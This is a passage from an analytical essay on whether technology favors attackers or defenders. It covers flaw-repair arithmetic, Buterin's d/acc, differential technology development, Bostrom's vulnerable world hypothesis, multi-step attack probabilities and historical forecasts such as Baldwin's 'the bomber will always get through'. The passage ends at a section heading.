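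More generally, if defenders fix a share r of the flaws they find, attackers can use

100x(1 − rx)

flaws. If each side finds every flaw, this comes to 100(1 − r), so better searching can't make up for poor repair. If r is one half or less, every improvement that the two sides share helps attackers, all the way to the end. For defenders to be no worse off with perfect search tools than they were when each side found 10 percent, they would have to fix about 91 percent of the flaws.

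The general argument leaves out the share of flaws that defenders fix, which depends on engineers, customers and old machines. That share takes the deployment gap into account, since a repair doesn't protect anyone until it is running on the machine that attackers reach. Mozilla's point that flaws are finite is about x, while Schneier's proviso that defenders must make the fixes and get them to users quickly is about r.

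Extra money doesn't remove the problem if defenders spend it on finding flaws. Suppose defenders find 90 of 100 flaws and attackers find only 20. If defenders repair every flaw they find, attackers can use 2 flaws on average, but if defenders repair only 60 percent of those flaws, attackers can use about 9. Better tools for both sides can even help the poorer side more, because the richer side already finds most of the flaws. If such tools raise the defenders' count from 90 to 95 and the attackers' from 20 to 60, attackers can use 3 flaws on average instead of 2, even with perfect repair.

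Some changes to the assumptions would help defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that automated tools may tend to find the same flaws. If attackers found only flaws that defenders had also found, and defenders repaired every flaw they found, attackers would have none left to exploit at any value of x. But if defenders repaired only 60 percent, attackers would still have 40 flaws once both sides had found them all.

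New code works against defenders because a program that keeps changing never has a fixed set of flaws. A company that uses AI to write software faster may also add flaws faster. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that defenders gain a decisive advantage in the long run only if they find large majorities of the flaws and do so faster than programmers add new ones.

Someone who is optimistic about defense can use the model, but has to show where a real contest lies on the curve and that defenders repair enough of what they find. Greater resources make these conditions easier to meet, but defenders can be much richer than attackers and still not meet them.

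### What adaptation needs

Adaptation also depends on facts that the general argument leaves out. Someone must have the money and time to build a countermeasure that works, and the defender must survive until it is ready.

One reader told Tabarrok that the argument assumes its conclusion, because it takes for granted that countermeasures stay cheap compared with new attacks. The reader added that a big enough change in the cost of defense can change which plans and supply chains are worth defending. Tabarrok agreed that defenders may face extra costs but said that people usually greatly overestimate them.

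That may well be true of most predictions, but the rule that a defender loses at most min(L, c) holds whether c is small or enormous. If nothing cheaper than the carrier will stop the drones, the most the navy can lose is the carrier, which is what the pessimist said. The rule can't show that a cheap countermeasure exists, and it is an open question whether some cheap and nearly ungovernable means of mass destruction could be discovered (Nielsen 2023, *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*).

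A countermeasure can also be worth its price to society as a whole but not to any single buyer. Suppose it costs $1 billion and would save each of 1,000 companies $10 million. Together they would save $10 billion, but no single company would pay $1 billion to save $10 million. A navy that owns its carriers doesn't have this problem, but people facing a new disease do, because much of the benefit of a good defense goes to people who didn't pay for it. Governments can solve the problem, but anyone who argues that defenders will adapt needs a reason to think governments will solve it in time.

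Delay adds a cost that min(L, c) leaves out. If a new kind of attack does $1 billion of damage a month and defenders need two years to build and install a countermeasure, they lose $24 billion first, even if the countermeasure is almost free. Oil users had an advantage because prices rose long before the oil ran out, which warned them of scarcity and made it profitable for others to find substitutes. There is no similar price signal before the first attack of a new kind. People can act on forecasts instead, but only if they believe them.

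Another reader's main objection to Tabarrok's theory concerned speed. The reader's first example was a generative adversarial network, a machine-learning method in which one neural network produces fakes while another learns to spot them. The two can improve together, but if one gets too far ahead, the other never recovers. The second example was foxes and rabbits. When rabbits become scarce, foxes starve or have fewer young, and the rabbits recover. Such balances survive when change is slow compared with how fast each side adapts. The reader expected one side to win outright after a large, rapid shift, and feared that AI could soon help a small group make a pathogen to which humanity would have no chance to adapt.

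Someone answered that fox and rabbit numbers swing wildly but seldom reach zero, so the system is stable. The first reader agreed, but said this was because habitats are large and full of hiding places. In a sealed jar of plants and insects, local extinctions are common. If attackers can reach more of the world at once, people may have fewer places to wait out an attack and recover.

These are analogies, and none shows which kind of system human society is. A third reader took a middle view, that adaptation usually makes the overall change smaller than the change in any one part, but that a small change sometimes sets off a much larger one. Still, the argument about speed suggests measuring how fast an attack improves and spreads, and comparing that with how fast defenders find, build and install a response. If defenders take two years and attackers need two weeks to change their method,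 society may never reach Tabarrok's equilibrium.

Tabarrok's own example shows why the first attack matters. In 1963, a man with a rifle killed President Kennedy as he rode in an open car. The country survived and could protect later presidents better. According to The Course Correct's *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance*, people usually make technologies safer this way, by using early versions and fixing the problems that appear, but they can't really do this with technologies that might cause a catastrophe.

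Deutsch's optimism has the same limit. He argues that the harm from an innovation is always finite while the good can be unlimited, except when the innovation destroys the growth of knowledge. An attack that killed everyone or permanently ended science would fall under that exception, and no one could learn from it afterward. Defenders need a countermeasure to such an attack in place beforehand, so someone has to choose which attack to prepare for and what to build.

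## The case for building specific defenses

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, doubts that the profit motive alone will lead people to make that choice well. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he agrees that new technology often fixes the problems older technology caused, but he thinks this happens because people work at it. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to protect it. Solar panels improved greatly because decades of concern about the climate led companies and governments to fund research.

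Tabarrok expects people to find countermeasures once attacks become damaging, whereas Buterin wants people to choose defenses in advance and speed up their development. He calls this program d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" mainly for defensive, though he also uses it for decentralized, democratic and differential. In his view, defense can win, but only if people build the right defenses.

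### What counts as a defensive technology

Buterin divides defenses into physical ones ("the world of atoms") and digital ones ("the world of bits"), and divides the physical ones by scale. Large-scale defenses include missile interceptors and sturdy infrastructure. He thinks people underrate the infrastructure, since he expects broken supply chains to kill more people in a nuclear war than the blasts and initial radiation would. Small-scale defenses protect against disease, for example by cleaning indoor air.

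Buterin divides defense in the world of bits by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defense protects against attacks where this is clear, such as a theft from a stranger's digital wallet. When reasonable people may disagree about who is attacking, as when two groups accuse each other of spreading lies, he calls the protection info defense. One of his examples is Community Notes, which adds a note to a post on the social network X when users from across the political spectrum approve it.

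Info defense is awkward for anyone who wants to measure the offense-defense balance, because people can't agree on who the attacker is.

In a follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin asks for tools that are better for building and protecting than for destroying, and that keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". Tools for living without long supply chains do well on both criteria, since it would be hard to hurt anyone with them. Buterin accepts that some technologies are hard to classify and that the same technology may play different roles at different times.

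Buterin prefers new defenses to tighter control because he distrusts whoever is in charge. Some people fear that only extreme surveillance could protect the world from future technologies, perhaps by making everyone wear a device that constantly uploads sound and video for machines to check. Buterin replies that the central authority is often the source of the danger. He points to the World Health Organization, which by his account took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. Good defenses also reduce the need for central control. If computers are hard to break into, for example, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers.

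Buterin's historical example is Switzerland, which leaves much of its power to cantons and referendums. He thinks it has survived partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. But mountains are more purely defensive than most inventions, because an army can't take them into a neighbor's territory.

### Changing the order of inventions

Buterin's program draws on what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called differential technological development. In a 2002 passage that Nielsen (2024) quotes in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Bostrom argued that people probably can't prevent a technology with large commercial potential, but can affect how fast different technologies arrive. He proposed slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous.

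In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues adapted the idea for governments and research funders, suggesting that they advance defensive, safety and substitute technologies. For a coal plant, a sea wall would be a defense against the effects of its emissions, carbon capture equipment would be a safety technology, and a solar farm would be a substitute.

Their coauthor Anders Sandberg explains why the order of inventions might matter more than bans. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, as nuclear weapons do, and to fail when people can develop it cheaply and out of sight. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg found no past ban that was completely effective. But even if people eventually invent everything important, they needn't do so in the most dangerous order. Sandberg sees no strong reason for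 vaccines to have come after long sea voyages, and thinks the reverse order would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows what a change of order could be worth. Suppose a new weapon will arrive in year 10 and the defense against it in year 15, and each year in between carries a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

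1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10 percent.

If people speed up the defense by three years, the gap shrinks to two years and the chance falls to about 4 percent. If they speed up both by three years, the chance stays at 10 percent and the danger comes sooner. If research on the defense brings it forward by three years but brings the weapon forward by four, the gap grows to six years and the chance rises to about 11 percent.

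This approach works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible.

Even experts find it hard to predict which technologies will favor defense. In the same 2002 paper, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, because it could help people manage other dangers. Nielsen suspects that few people would agree today. He has also heard some well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces obviously defensive and others call them obviously offensive. He finds it much easier to judge familiar technologies, such as flame-retardant building materials.

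The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that very powerful AI might arrive within a few years, before people could build all these defenses. His answer in *d/acc* was to gain time. One of his proposals would make the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over legally liable for catastrophic harm the AI causes with it. That would give each owner a reason to pay for security that mostly benefits other people, a reason the general argument about adaptation couldn't provide.

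Even Buterin, who founded d/acc, doesn't rely on defenses alone. If liability weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. He calls both measures stopgaps, because what takes a supercomputer now will probably run on a laptop in five years.

### A claim that people can test

A forecast that defense will win covers attacks and defenses that nobody has thought of yet, so it is hard to find evidence against it until it fails. A claim about one defense is much easier to check. For example, Buterin imagines people stopping a pandemic in 2042 with air filters and pocket virus testers. His scenario works if about 60 percent of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home when they test positive. Researchers could measure how well the filters work and run a drill to see how many people follow the advice, so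 planners could find out before a pandemic if only 20 percent do.

The conditional claim that defense will win if we build the right things is easier to test partly because it is weaker. It could be true even if nobody builds them and attackers win. Supporters could also excuse every failed defense by saying it wasn't one of the right ones. To prevent this, they have to name the technology and what it will achieve before the results come in.

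### Two rivals have two balances

The 2026 essay in The Course Correct supports some careful work on defenses but criticizes what it calls "naive defensive acceleration", the view that safety from new technologies comes mainly from speeding up defensive ones until defenders have the advantage. It first objects that people talk about a single balance between offense and defense when two rivals have two balances.

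Imagine that Countryland and Nationplace might each attack the other. Nationplace is mountainous, so Countryland must spend 3 on attack for every 1 that Nationplace spends on defense. Countryland is exposed, and Nationplace has built its forces for attack, so Nationplace needs to spend only 1 for every 6 that Countryland spends on defense. Defense has the advantage when Countryland attacks, and offense has it when Nationplace attacks. The essayist multiplies the two ratios to get a "compound" balance:

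(3/1) × (1/6) = 1/2

A result below 1 means that the rivalry as a whole favors offense.

An example shows why one would multiply these numbers. If Countryland spends a dollar on attack, Nationplace can offset it with 33 cents of defense. If Countryland spends the dollar on defense instead, Nationplace can overcome it with 17 cents of attack. Countryland is at a disadvantage either way, but spending on attack costs Nationplace about twice as much.

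The same is true of Nationplace. Its dollar of attack costs Countryland $6 to offset, while its dollar of defense costs Countryland only $3 to overcome. Each country therefore has a reason to arm for attack and to fear that the other will strike first. (This doesn't show that either would gain from a war, because the ratios leave out what the territory is worth and what the war would destroy.)

Suppose Countryland builds border walls that raise the second ratio from 1/6 to 1. The compound balance rises from 1/2 to 3, and both countries now get more from defense. If they were alone in the world, the walls would be well worth building.

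But a third country, Stateground, has secretly stockpiled highly contagious germs. It has never used them against Countryland because the disease might spread back to its own people, whom it can't afford to protect. The walls would keep the disease inside Countryland, so they make the attack much safer to launch. The essayist supposes that the balance between these two countries is now 1 to 50 and takes a geometric mean with the other rivalry:

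√(3 × 1/50) ≈ 1/4

By this measure, the three countries together now favor offense, even though Countryland bought only walls.

The essayist admits that nobody knows how best to combine balances, and an average seems a poor guide for a country that one attack could destroy. The story also works only if walls stop nearly all travel. Still, the basic mechanism is plausible. Stateground held back because its own weapon could also hurt it, and Countryland's defense removed that danger.

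Nielsen gives similar cases, including the worry that a missile shield could make its owner more willing to strike first. Invaders have supposedly spread smallpox on purpose, relying on their own immunity. A vaccine could similarly protect a modern attacker whose victims didn't have it.

Buterin's preference for open technology is a good answer to the vaccine case, because a vaccine gives an attacker much less of an advantage if the victims have it too. But openness doesn't help with the walls, and it lets people defend things that others want to change. *Beyond defensive technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of research that makes AI models harder to trick, which a dictator could use to build surveillance that citizens can't fool.

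### Attackers who are always outsiders

Much of the objection doesn't apply if the attacker is a lone terrorist. The public is always the defender, so there is only one balance to improve, and no rival government will feel threatened and arm itself. Fear of infection also doesn't deter a terrorist who is willing to die, so a defense can't remove that restraint. The Course Correct grants that it makes sense to treat the good guys as always defending in cases like lone-wolf bioterrorism, and calls some defensive acceleration "very promising".

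Better statecraft, the essayist's preferred remedy, is also least effective against these attackers. A treaty doesn't deter someone whom no government controls, and Sandberg expects bans to fail against weapons that people can develop cheaply in secret.

Part of the objection remains, because governments will own the same defenses. A country that stockpiles vaccines to guard against bioterrorism can also use them to protect its soldiers during a germ attack of its own. Its neighbors may reasonably wonder which use it intends.

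### Defensive in use as well as in name

A technology favors defenders in practice if attacks become more expensive once everyone likely to get the technology has it. A trial that gives it only to defenders can't show whether this happens. Suppose breaking into a company costs skilled attackers $100,000. If only the company has a new tool for finding flaws, the cost rises to $300,000, but if the attackers have it too, the cost falls to $80,000. A trial with only the company would make the tool look defensive, even though releasing it to everyone would help attackers.

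One response is to keep the tool away from attackers. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes "differential access", which means giving computer defenders better access to AI than attackers get. In the example, this could keep the cost of a break-in near $300,000 until attackers stole the tool or built their own, so the evidence would have to include how long that would take. Someone would also have to decide who counts as a defender, and Buterin wants technologies that don't depend on trusting whoever makes such decisions.

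Encryption passes the test for keeping messages private, but that result wouldn't apply to every goal, because ransomware gangs use the same mathematics to lock their victims' files.

A trial isn't enough to evaluate a defense against other countries, because much depends on how rivals respond. Researchers would need to find out whether those rivals bought more weapons, chose different targets or turned to an attack that the defense had made safer for them. The answer could change as the technology spread, which is one reason Nielsen wants regular, independent evaluations. He notes that funders increasingly choose projects because they seem defensive, and he worries that some will create more problems than they solve.

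## The case for expecting offense to win, held to the same standard

Pessimists expect attackers to be able to do more harm with the same resources over time. One reason is that attackers need only one flaw, as Mozilla conceded. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that this especially disadvantages infrastructure such as power grids, although frequently updated software such as the Chrome browser avoids much of the problem.

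If a defender stops 99 percent of attempts and attackers try n times, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each attack independently has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent after 100 attempts and 95 percent after 300. Even a very good defender therefore eventually loses to attackers who can keep trying.

Pessimists also argue that destroying is cheaper than protecting. A match costs a few cents and can burn down a house that took a year to build. That comparison is a little unfair, because the defender only has to stop the fire, not build another house. But stopping an attack can be expensive too. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) gives the example of buildings where one master key opens every door. If someone publishes a weakness in such locks, owners all over the world have to replace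 them by hand, whereas a software company can send out a fix over the internet.

The most worrying possibility is that some discoveries have no affordable defense. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises this as a problem for defensive acceleration, which would have to block every weapon of mass destruction. That strategy may be hopeless if even one future technology is much easier to turn into a weapon than to defend against.

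### The urn and the easy bomb

The best-known argument of this kind is in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares inventing to pulling balls out of an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided one so far through luck rather than care, and that they can't uninvent a technology once they have it.

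Nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but the physicist Leo Szilard couldn't have known this when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard couldn't have explained the danger to other physicists without spreading the secret, and somebody else would soon have discovered it anyway. Governments could have tried to confiscate all the glass and batteries, but people would probably have accepted this only after a few cities had been destroyed.

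Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city whatever the punishment, which is more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Suppose 80 of them try, and defenders stop 99 percent of attempts. On average, fewer than one city is lost, and civilization survives. But if the weapon is a germ that can kill billions after a single release, the same defense leaves a 55 percent chance of catastrophe. The argument that one success is enough should therefore worry us more when a single success does more damage.

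The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from acting, the world can't reliably solve global problems, and people have many different motives, with a few willing to destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

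Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability:

- Type 1: a weapon is so destructive and easy to use that a few people with extreme motives would almost certainly devastate civilization. Easy nuclear bombs are an example.
- Type 2a: powerful actors can devastate civilization and have a reason to. If missile submarines had been easy to track during the Cold War, each superpower might have hoped to strike first and escape retaliation.
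- Type 2b: a great many people each have a reason to do slight damage that adds up to devastation, as in a much worse version of global warming.
- Type 0: a technology has a hidden danger that causes devastation by accident.

Bostrom uses an American bomb test in 1954 to show how easily scientists can miss a hidden danger. The bomb's designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium wouldn't contribute to the explosion. Luckily, the earlier calculation that a nuclear explosion wouldn't set the atmosphere on fire contained no such mistake.

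Types 2b and 0 involve no attack, so a world could be vulnerable in Bostrom's sense even if defenders beat every attacker.

### From possible to likely

Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. This modest claim is hard to dispute. Nielsen supports it by estimating that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity, so the price of energy isn't what keeps nuclear weapons out of most people's hands.

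Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium. Fire would be almost unknown there, since carbon dioxide usually puts fires out. But magnesium burns hot enough to break carbon dioxide down and release more oxygen. The first chemist to make a little oxygen and a strong spark might therefore set the whole landscape alight, a danger no one could have inferred from the planet's long history without fires.

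Still, a thought experiment shows only that something is conceivable. If an optimist imagined a cheap shield that stopped every weapon, that would be no reason to expect one. Nielsen suggests a rough converse of Bostrom's hypothesis, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even with today's weak policing and governance. Many positions lie between the two hypotheses, and imagining an extreme case doesn't tell us which is right.

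In Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson asks for data to support the common warning that small groups can do more and more damage with bombs, germs or computers. He has yet to see anyone show such a trend for any of these. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do and rated the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons about equal on one index of lethality per dollar.

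Anyone who claims that small groups are already becoming more dangerous should have to address Hanson's evidence. But a flat trend is no better evidence here than it was for Tabarrok. In 1940, no one could have predicted from past bombings that a single bomb would destroy a city five years later. A reader of Hanson's post also pointed out that someone who steals a weapon doesn't pay what it cost to build.

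Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, criticizes Bostrom's urn metaphor for treating invention as essentially random, when engineers develop new technologies step by step from existing ones. Researchers could therefore map possible technologies and find the dangerous ones in advance. (Bostrom does allow that the balls might have textures that give clues to their color.) Such a map would help pessimists replace a general fear with an argument about specific mechanisms, but it would also help anyone looking for a weapon.

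Other critics mainly object to Bostrom's remedy. He argues that a general ability to survive black balls would require much stronger policing and global governance. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn that this leads to surveillance of the whole planet, and that a global security elite might pursue its own interests in humanity's name. This is a serious objection to the policy, but a black ball could exist even if every way of guarding against it were terrible.

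### An attack is a chain of steps

The argument that attackers need only one success leaves out the steps that success can require. Lohn notes that an intruder may have to contact a computer without triggering the firewall, install a program without triggering the antivirus software, and then move data without looking suspicious. A mistake at any stage could end the attack.

Suppose an attack takes ten steps, and each is 90 percent likely to escape notice. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten escape notice is

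0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 percent.

A defender who misses nine steps out of ten would still catch about two attacks out of three. To catch 99 percent of attacks, the defender would need to notice only about 37 percent of the steps.

Attackers can answer by trying again. If they run n campaigns of k steps each, and each step escapes notice with probability q, the chance that at least one campaign succeeds is

1 − (1 − qᵏ)ⁿ

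For campaigns of ten steps, this gives:

| Chance that each step escapes notice | One campaign | Five campaigns | 100 campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 88% | nearly 100% |
| 75% | 6% | 25% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 9% |

Much therefore depends on what attackers lose when an attempt fails. Lohn points out that they lose little unless the failure reveals their methods or equipment and makes later attempts harder. A burglar who goes to prison after one failure doesn't get 100 tries, but a criminal hacker might if he lives in a country that protects hackers.

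The 35 percent figure also depends on the steps being independent. Suppose all ten alarms rely on the same log, and nine out of ten attackers know how to erase it. Each step still has a 90 percent chance of escaping notice, but now the whole attack does too. In this common-cause failure, ten alarms catch no more attacks than one would. A stolen administrator's password could have a similar effect. Dependence can also help the defender, as when a faint early warning makes the staff watch more closely.

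Defenders may not see some steps, such as when attackers search public source code for flaws on their own computers. If only four of the ten steps are visible, the chance of escaping notice rises to 66 percent. An attack may also need very few steps. The Heartbleed flaw let attackers read private information from servers that websites had to leave open to their users, so attackers had few other defenses to get past.

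Finally, a defender who notices an attack still has to stop it. If the staff act in time on only half of the steps they notice, an attacker's chance of getting through all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. That attacks are chains is a good reply, but a defender who relies on it has to show that the steps are visible, that the alarms don't share a weakness, and that someone will respond.

### Nine arguments on each side

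The two lists of nine arguments that Lohn collected include "attackers only need one success" for offense and "attackers must penetrate all defenses" for defense. Both can be true, because an attacker has to complete every step within a campaign but needs only one campaign to work. In the formula above, the defensive argument is about k and the offensive one is about n.

Other arguments are also roughly matched by arguments for the other side. Attackers choose when to strike, but attacks take time to prepare. Defenders benefit from sharing information about attacks, but they also share software, so one flaw can expose many of them.

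Lohn asks how AI would change each of these arguments, but doesn't weigh them against each other or decide who has had the advantage so far. He finds no single answer to whether AI will help offense or defense. If AI lets attackers run twice as many campaigns, for instance, defenders must roughly halve each campaign's chance of success to keep break-ins at the same level. But more campaigns also give defenders more chances to trace the attackers. CSET, the research center where Lohn works, adds in a summary that defenders could gain more from AI than attackers if it works reliably and defenders keep up with newly found flaws, but that this is "far from guaranteed".

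Having nine arguments on each side isn't evidence that the sides are evenly matched, since splitting one argument into four would make it twelve against nine. The advantages also differ in size. Eight that each raise the attacker's costs by 10 percent would together roughly double them, while a single offensive advantage might cut those costs by a factor of a thousand. And many advantages help only if people use them. Defenders can observe their own networks, for example, but someone has to be watching, which fits the National Cyber Security Centre's argument that defense is organizational.

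The size of an advantage can also depend on whether the two sides find the same flaws, as it did in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. Lohn imagines a strong defensive AI that finds and blocks a million likely methods of attack, and a weak offensive AI that finds only a thousand. If the million are 99.9 percent of all possible methods and each AI finds methods at random, the attacker has a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that the defender missed. If the defender finds everything the attacker does, the chance is zero. A list of such factors identifies what forecasters still need to measure.

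### Pessimistic forecasts that failed

Forecasts that offense would win have sometimes been badly wrong. A few examples can't show that pessimists are usually wrong, and mistakes in the other direction are easy to find. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, speaking as "an expert in explosives", said the atomic bomb would never go off. But the pessimists' failed forecasts do show what they could have known at the time.

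Before 1914, Europe's armies had so much faith in attacking that historians speak of a "cult of the offensive". Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks, and France planned an immediate attack of its own. Europe's armies could point to Bismarck's quick victories and, more recently, to Japan's capture of Port Arthur from Russia in 1905. Japan took it after repeated assaults on its fortifications, and many officers concluded that determined infantry could still win.

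But those assaults had cost Japan tens of thousands of casualties. Trenches had held up the Union army outside Petersburg for nine months in the American Civil War, and Boer riflemen had stopped several British attacks in 1899. Ivan Bloch, a Polish banker, used evidence of this kind to predict that the next great war would be a long stalemate. So the generals of 1914 had good reason to doubt that one great power could quickly overrun another. On August 22, more than 20,000 French soldiers died, and by the end of the year the western front was a line of trenches from the sea to Switzerland.

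Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, concludes that offense dominance is "more often imagined than real" and that imagining it is dangerous, so expecting offense to win is not automatically the cautious choice. Suppose a surprise attack would turn a country's 1-to-2 disadvantage in troops into a 2-to-1 advantage. If attackers need 3 to 1 to win, the surprise achieves little. But if leaders believe that 1.5 to 1 is enough, they may think a surprise attack will win the war, and they will fear that their rival thinks so too. Van Evera notes the opposite argument, that easy conquest should make leaders more careful because they could lose everything, but finds very few policymakers who reasoned that way.

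In November 1932, the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". He had better evidence than the generals of 1914. In June 1917, German bombers had killed 162 people in a daytime raid that included London, and every bomber had returned. By 1932, Britain's newest light bomber could outrun most of its fighters. Observers and listening devices gave defenders only a few minutes' warning, which was often too short for fighters to climb to the bombers' height.

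Other evidence favored defense. In May 1918, Germany lost six of the 38 Gotha bombers it sent to England, and its bombers didn't return during that war. At that loss rate, less than a fifth of a bomber force would be left after ten raids. As with the ten-step attack, a campaign that needs many raids can fail even if most bombers get through each time.

In February 1935, Robert Watson-Watt and Arnold Wilkins showed that they could use reflected radio waves to detect a bomber about eight miles away. Baldwin became prime minister again that June, and his government helped pay for a chain of radar stations. By the summer of 1940, these stations could spot aircraft up to about 100 miles away, and control rooms used their reports to send fast new fighters to meet the attackers. Germany lost about 1,700 aircraft in the Battle of Britain and never won the control of the air it wanted for an invasion.

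Many bombers did get through, especially at night, when fighters could rarely find them. The bombing from September 1940 to May 1941 killed about 40,000 civilians, but in 1937 British planners had expected 600,000 deaths in the first sixty days of a war. Baldwin was right that some bombers would reach their targets, but with ordinary bombs that wasn't enough to defeat Britain.

In 1932, Baldwin had good evidence that Britain couldn't stop bombers. But his claim that the bomber would "always" get through also covered defenses nobody had invented yet, and he had no evidence about those.

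## Is a trend or a theory enough, or is a mechanism needed?

Baldwin could have forecast the danger from bombers by counting how many got through in earlier raids, or by working through the details of the next raid, such as how fast the bombers would fly and how much warning the fighters would get. The first method, which psychologists call the outside view, relies on similar past cases, as trend arguments do. The second, which they call the inside view, relies on the details of the case at hand, as arguments from a mechanism do.

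Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that people tend to treat each problem as unique, and that forecasts based on plans and scenarios are too optimistic. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells Kahneman's story of a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members' written estimates of how long the work would take ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40 percent had given up and none of the others had finished in less than seven years. The team carried on, finished eight years later, and produced a curriculum that schools rarely used.

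Flyvbjerg found the same optimism in construction. Rail projects cost on average 45 percent more than forecast and roads 20 percent more, and the forecasts did not improve over the 70 years the data covered. Flyvbjerg recommends choosing a class of similar finished projects, finding how their results varied, and placing the new project within that range. This avoids the errors forecasters make when they imagine how events will go.

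That is a good reason to be wary of people explaining why a defense they designed will work. It is also a good reason to be wary of vivid stories about attacks, so Tabarrok's record deserves some weight. But Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view can miss unprecedented extreme outcomes, and that similar cases are harder to find when a technology is new. Much of the worry about AI and engineered germs is about cases like these.

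### Which past cases count as similar

Baldwin could have reached opposite conclusions from the outside view alone. The German raid of June 1917 suggested that bombers would get through, and the losses of May 1918 suggested that a long campaign would fail. The past cases differ much more for someone estimating the deaths from a future attack with an engineered germ. Such an attack resembles both the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States, and the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed tens of millions around the world.

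Flyvbjerg wants a reference class broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison. Rail planners can meet both conditions because many rail lines have been finished. With a new kind of weapon, a forecaster who keeps only the comparable cases may have none left.

An entry on the forum LessWrong notes that people also use the term "outside view" more loosely than they used to, and EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* mentions a proposal to replace both terms with clearer ones. The loose usage matters because the same term can describe both Flyvbjerg's evidence, which comes from counting hundreds of projects, and a comparison of AI with the printing press, which involves no such counting.

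Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, point out that even a simple inference from past cases requires a judgment about which similarities matter. That judgment has to come from something other than the cases themselves, such as an argument that the same causes are at work. Nobody would predict a drug's effect on people from its effect on plants, however many plants they had tested. So anyone who relies on a trend already has a rough view of the mechanism, even if they never state it.

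### What medicine requires

Philosophers of medicine have debated this question especially carefully because doctors must constantly decide whether a treatment works. In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*, Russo and Williamson (2007) held that before concluding that one thing causes another, people normally need to establish both that the two are correlated, after allowing for other factors that could explain the link, and that some mechanism accounts for the correlation.

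Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, gives the example of mobile phones. Two large studies found a link between the heaviest phone use and certain cancers. But the International Agency for Research on Cancer found only weak evidence of a mechanism. It thought chance or bias was the most likely explanation and didn't conclude that phones cause cancer. Similarly, if break-ins fall after companies buy a new security product, the product may have worked, or the attackers may have been busy elsewhere.

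The main objection to requiring a mechanism is that good trials can be enough on their own. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, notes that people took aspirin for a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that general anesthesia is still not well understood. Waiting for a mechanism can also lead to deaths. In the nineteenth century, Ignaz Semmelweis had evidence that antiseptic procedures reduced a deadly fever among new mothers, but other doctors rejected it, arguably because there was no germ theory yet to explain it. According to *Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011), some epidemiologists want a mechanism first, while others treat it as a "black box" that they don't need to understand.

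Williamson replies that people need evidence that some mechanism exists, but they don't need to know its details. If enough large, well-run trials agree, they can supply this evidence by ruling out chance and bias. Howick suspects this is circular, because it infers a mechanism from the effect that the mechanism was supposed to help establish. Still, both accept that people can reasonably believe in a treatment they can't explain if the trials are good enough.

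Forecasts about offense and defense can rarely draw on randomized trials. Nobody can give a missile shield to fifty countries chosen at random, withhold it from fifty others, and compare how many wars follow. Trials are possible for some smaller defenses, such as a login method that a company gives to half its staff, but they measure how well the defense works against attackers who may not have noticed it yet.

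### A convincing mechanism that failed

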